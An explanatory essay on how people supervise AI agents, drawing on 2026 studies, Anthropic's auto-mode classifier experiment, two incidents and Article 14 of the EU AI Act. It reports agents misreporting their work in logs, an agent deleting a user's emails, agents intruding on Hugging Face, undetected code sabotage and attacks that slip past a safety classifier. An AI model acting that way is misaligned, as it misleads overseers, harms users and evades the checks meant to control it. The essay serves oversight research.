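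Nearly all of this is the agent's own account of its work, whereas a tank's gauge measures the level independently of the controller. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

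An AI agent's actions also have no agreed normal range. Any operator would consider a tank too full at 90%, but deleting 400 files may be a disaster in one task and exactly what the user wanted in another. The supervisor has to compare the agent's actions with their own instructions, which are often incomplete. People also change their minds while the agent works. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five out of six, and decided that was good enough.

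A coding agent can also write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of a word), while an average adult reads about 5.3. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper usually ran three sessions at once, which could raise the ratio to about 19 to 26. Agents pause, for example while tests run, but they still leave a lot to read. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, a single request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at 238 words a minute.

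### Long plans that are usually right

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Uwe Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise fleets of AI agents. The agents' plans often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, and sometimes to several hundred. Most are fine, but occasionally an agent draws a wrong conclusion or forgets an instruction, and the mistake may be in the middle of a paragraph that sounds as confident and convincing as the rest. Friedrichsen calls this "probably the worst UI and UX possible" for somebody whose job is to catch rare errors.

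Suppose an agent's plan has 200 lines of 12 words each, which takes about 10 minutes to read, and one plan in 50 contains a serious mistake. A developer who reads every word will spend more than eight hours reading for each mistake they find, assuming they spot every one. If the agent improves until only one plan in 500 is wrong, that rises to about 83 hours. Few developers would keep reading every word, and few employers would pay them to do it.

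Friedrichsen accepts that an office worker usually has more time to react than a plant operator. But companies adopt agents to work faster, so the person checking them is often in a hurry too. Friedrichsen's only suggestion for replacing the long plan is to ask the people who design control rooms.

One set of figures partly contradicts this argument. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of approval prompts, so they are evidently reading at least some of each plan. But a developer can reject a plan over its general approach, which is obvious from the first few lines, and still miss a mistake further down. Approval prompts are short, but they fit Friedrichsen's description of rare errors better, because almost all of them are harmless and people approve almost all of them.

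### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week. The developers put most of their effort into the stages before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and went back and forth with the agent over the plan. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed.

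One likely reason is that they gave agents small tasks, which were soon finished. Another is that stepping in halfway didn't work very well. One developer found that a redirected agent never quite got back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing finished work was also hard, because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. If the agent corrected a mistake, the developer had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To save time, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code that passed its tests was correct. Some relied on the agent most for work they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding every line "looked legit". Another gave the same task to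 two agents and felt safer if they agreed, but agreement is a good check only if the agents make different mistakes.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so developers at other companies may have different habits. The small size of the tasks is a bigger limitation, because developers who leave agents running for hours can't rely on a quick review of a few changed files.

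Usage records cover far more people but show less about what they were thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, and compares users with different levels of experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
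| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because experienced users take on harder tasks, or because users who approve every action can reject one without interrupting. An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records also don't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't, which matters most for safety.

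The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch from start to finish. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in 1,000) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and people can watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, which is its equivalent of a takeover request. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when an agent is unsure, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, just as the Tempe test car didn't request a takeover.

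### Better summaries, more confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people find mistakes made by an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display, which listed the agent's steps and added summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium in Seattle. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find one of the ticket prices and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

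The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the flowchart may have done worst because it shows little except the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

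For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log and the screenshots, then compared this display with the original. Half of the answers that participants checked were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and average times.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were right | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
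| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants detected the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. They found them about 40 seconds faster, but were also more confident when they missed one. The green tick beside each completed requirement may be partly to blame. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a tick.

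Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

### Dashboards for several agents

A person supervising several agents needs to know which one to look at first. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues had missed agents that were stuck or waiting for an answer, and had lost track of which task was in which window. The researchers built a dashboard that shows the state of every agent and flags those that need input, and tools for planning and recording the work. They tested it with 16 developers, who did short coding tasks with and without it.

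With the new tools, the developers completed 63% more work items in a given time and supervised one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tools to their usual setup. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to follow doesn't by itself make it easier to check or correct. Some control room displays had the same limitation.

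In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to give agents' work something like a normal range. Their display has one row per project, with a progress bar, and colour marks projects that are blocked or waiting for a decision. A separate agent writes a checklist for each project, so the agents doing the work don't set their own targets. When an agent finishes something, it submits a short "receipt" with supporting files. The software moves the bar only after confirming that the item is on the checklist and that the files match. Older estimates appear in a lighter shade.

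Suppose a set of 30 test runs makes up 30% of a project. If an agent completes six more of them, the bar moves by

(6 / 30) × 30 = 6 percentage points

In November 2026, one of the researchers' own workspaces held 36 projects, ten of which were blocked or waiting for somebody. Finding those ten at a glance is better than searching through old conversations. But a receipt shows only that a file exists and hasn't changed, so the bar will still move towards 100% if the tests measured the wrong thing or the checklist left out something important. About 30 people in the lab use the display. Ye and colleagues have planned a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table but haven't carried it out.

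*AgentGUI* (2026) describes another interface for watching and steering long-running agents. Its small user study suggests that the interface makes the agents' work easier to follow. The experiment on steering used an automated manager, so nobody yet knows how well a person would correct agents using the interface.

### Automated checks

Another approach is to stop asking people about every action. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. A separate automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

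Anthropic compared this check with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic published enough totals to reconstruct the full result.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
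|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Commands that got past the classifier were therefore more likely to get past people too, so a human check after an automated one may add less protection than the testers' overall refusal rate suggests.

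People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline would be expected from vigilance research. But even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, which is almost more worrying.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work without interruption. The biggest gap in the reported results is how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and users will switch off one that blocks too much.

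Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

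Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe. But Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

An automated monitor that only warns people may be much less effective than one that blocks. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect an agent's sabotage of their code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some explained that they hadn't paid much attention to the alerts.

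### Two incidents in 2026

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that to intervene, a person has to understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Two incidents in 2026 show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw an agent deleting messages from an email inbox. Yue noticed and understood the problem almost immediately but couldn't stop the agent from a phone, and had to run to the computer it was working on. The time condition failed because acting took far too long, so a clearer log of the deletions would not have helped. If an agent deletes two messages a second and the computer is 90 seconds away, it will delete 180 messages before anybody can stop it, compared with ten if a stop button on the phone works within five seconds.

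From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents intruded on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An alert came on 19 July, and the link to the intrusion emerged the next day. Even an instant response to the alert could not have prevented the harm, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier. A stop button could have helped only if a warning had come sooner.

Late detection still has some value, because people can repair the damage and change the system before the problem recurs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this slower oversight, which looks for problems across many cases, from real-time oversight. An organization needs both, but it shouldn't count a review a week later as a way to stop an agent.

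### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interfaces. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

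- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Another article requires organizations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

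These rules do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

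Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then, because a system is high-risk only if it belongs to one of those groups. An agent that tidies an inbox or writes ordinary business software probably belongs to none of them. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

Article 14 covers both failures in the 2026 incidents, since it requires monitoring and a way to stop the system. However, it sets no time limit or minimum success rate, so a company could provide a log, a training course and a stop button without finding out how many errors its staff catch. An unannounced test with a planted dangerous command, like Anthropic's, would be a more convincing way to show that people can oversee a system "effectively".

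### Can people keep up?

Friedrichsen and the dashboard designers expect better interfaces to help, although none thinks an interface can solve everything. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work all day gets tired and practises their own skills less, so they become less able to judge the next piece of work. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

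Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools would help, but they object that an explanation is useful only to someone who is still paying attention and still knows the subject, and that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting. The 12 people who became more confident in wrong answers are a small piece of evidence for this. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. Evidence that supervising agents reduces skill over months is thinner, and relies partly on self-reports and on research into other kinds of AI use.

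The problem gets worse if agents delegate to each other. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that delegation speeds up activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. They add that having an operator present doesn't prove that anybody is overseeing the system. The comparison of reading and writing speeds supports this for operators who try to follow every step, since no layout can make a person read 20 times faster.

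A supervisor doesn't have to read every step, though, just as a tank operator doesn't have to read every sensor. Automated monitors can read all of the text and pass a few cases to a person. For routine approvals, the evidence favours this division of labour, since the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But only the user can decide whether the result is what they wanted, for example whether five recipes out of six are enough, or whether the agent was right to assume that the family lives outside the state.

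A monitor like this has the same weaknesses as any other alarm system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether the supervisor catches them. The same errors could regularly test the monitor too. They would also give supervisors something to find, which might keep them more alert than hours of harmless prompts.

### What a pause can and cannot do

Supervisors of coding agents have a major advantage over pilots because an agent can usually wait while they work out what is wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. If an agent stops at one in the morning and nobody answers until eight, the company loses seven hours of the agent's work. Developers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo most changes. Being stopped is therefore a safe state for a coding agent, and it should stop readily when it is unsure.

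Pausing an agent is less safe if other things depend on it. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new. One that answers customers or runs part of a network can't stop without interrupting a service. Hundreds of agents that all wait for the same person will form a queue, as the taxis in San Francisco did.

Pausing an agent cannot undo what it has already done, and nobody can recall a payment that has cleared or a secret that has appeared on a public website. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, such as sending a message to a customer. An AI model classified the actions, and the share will probably grow as agents take on work outside software.

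Because irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do, it is practical to require human approval only for those. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. At a minute each, a person could check those in eight minutes, whereas checking all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours. Ten agents would produce 80 approval prompts a day, which is more than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. Designers can reduce the number of prompts by making more actions reversible. For example, a mail program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and an agent can move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Each delay gives the supervisor time to intervene, but it helps only if something alerts them before the time runs out.
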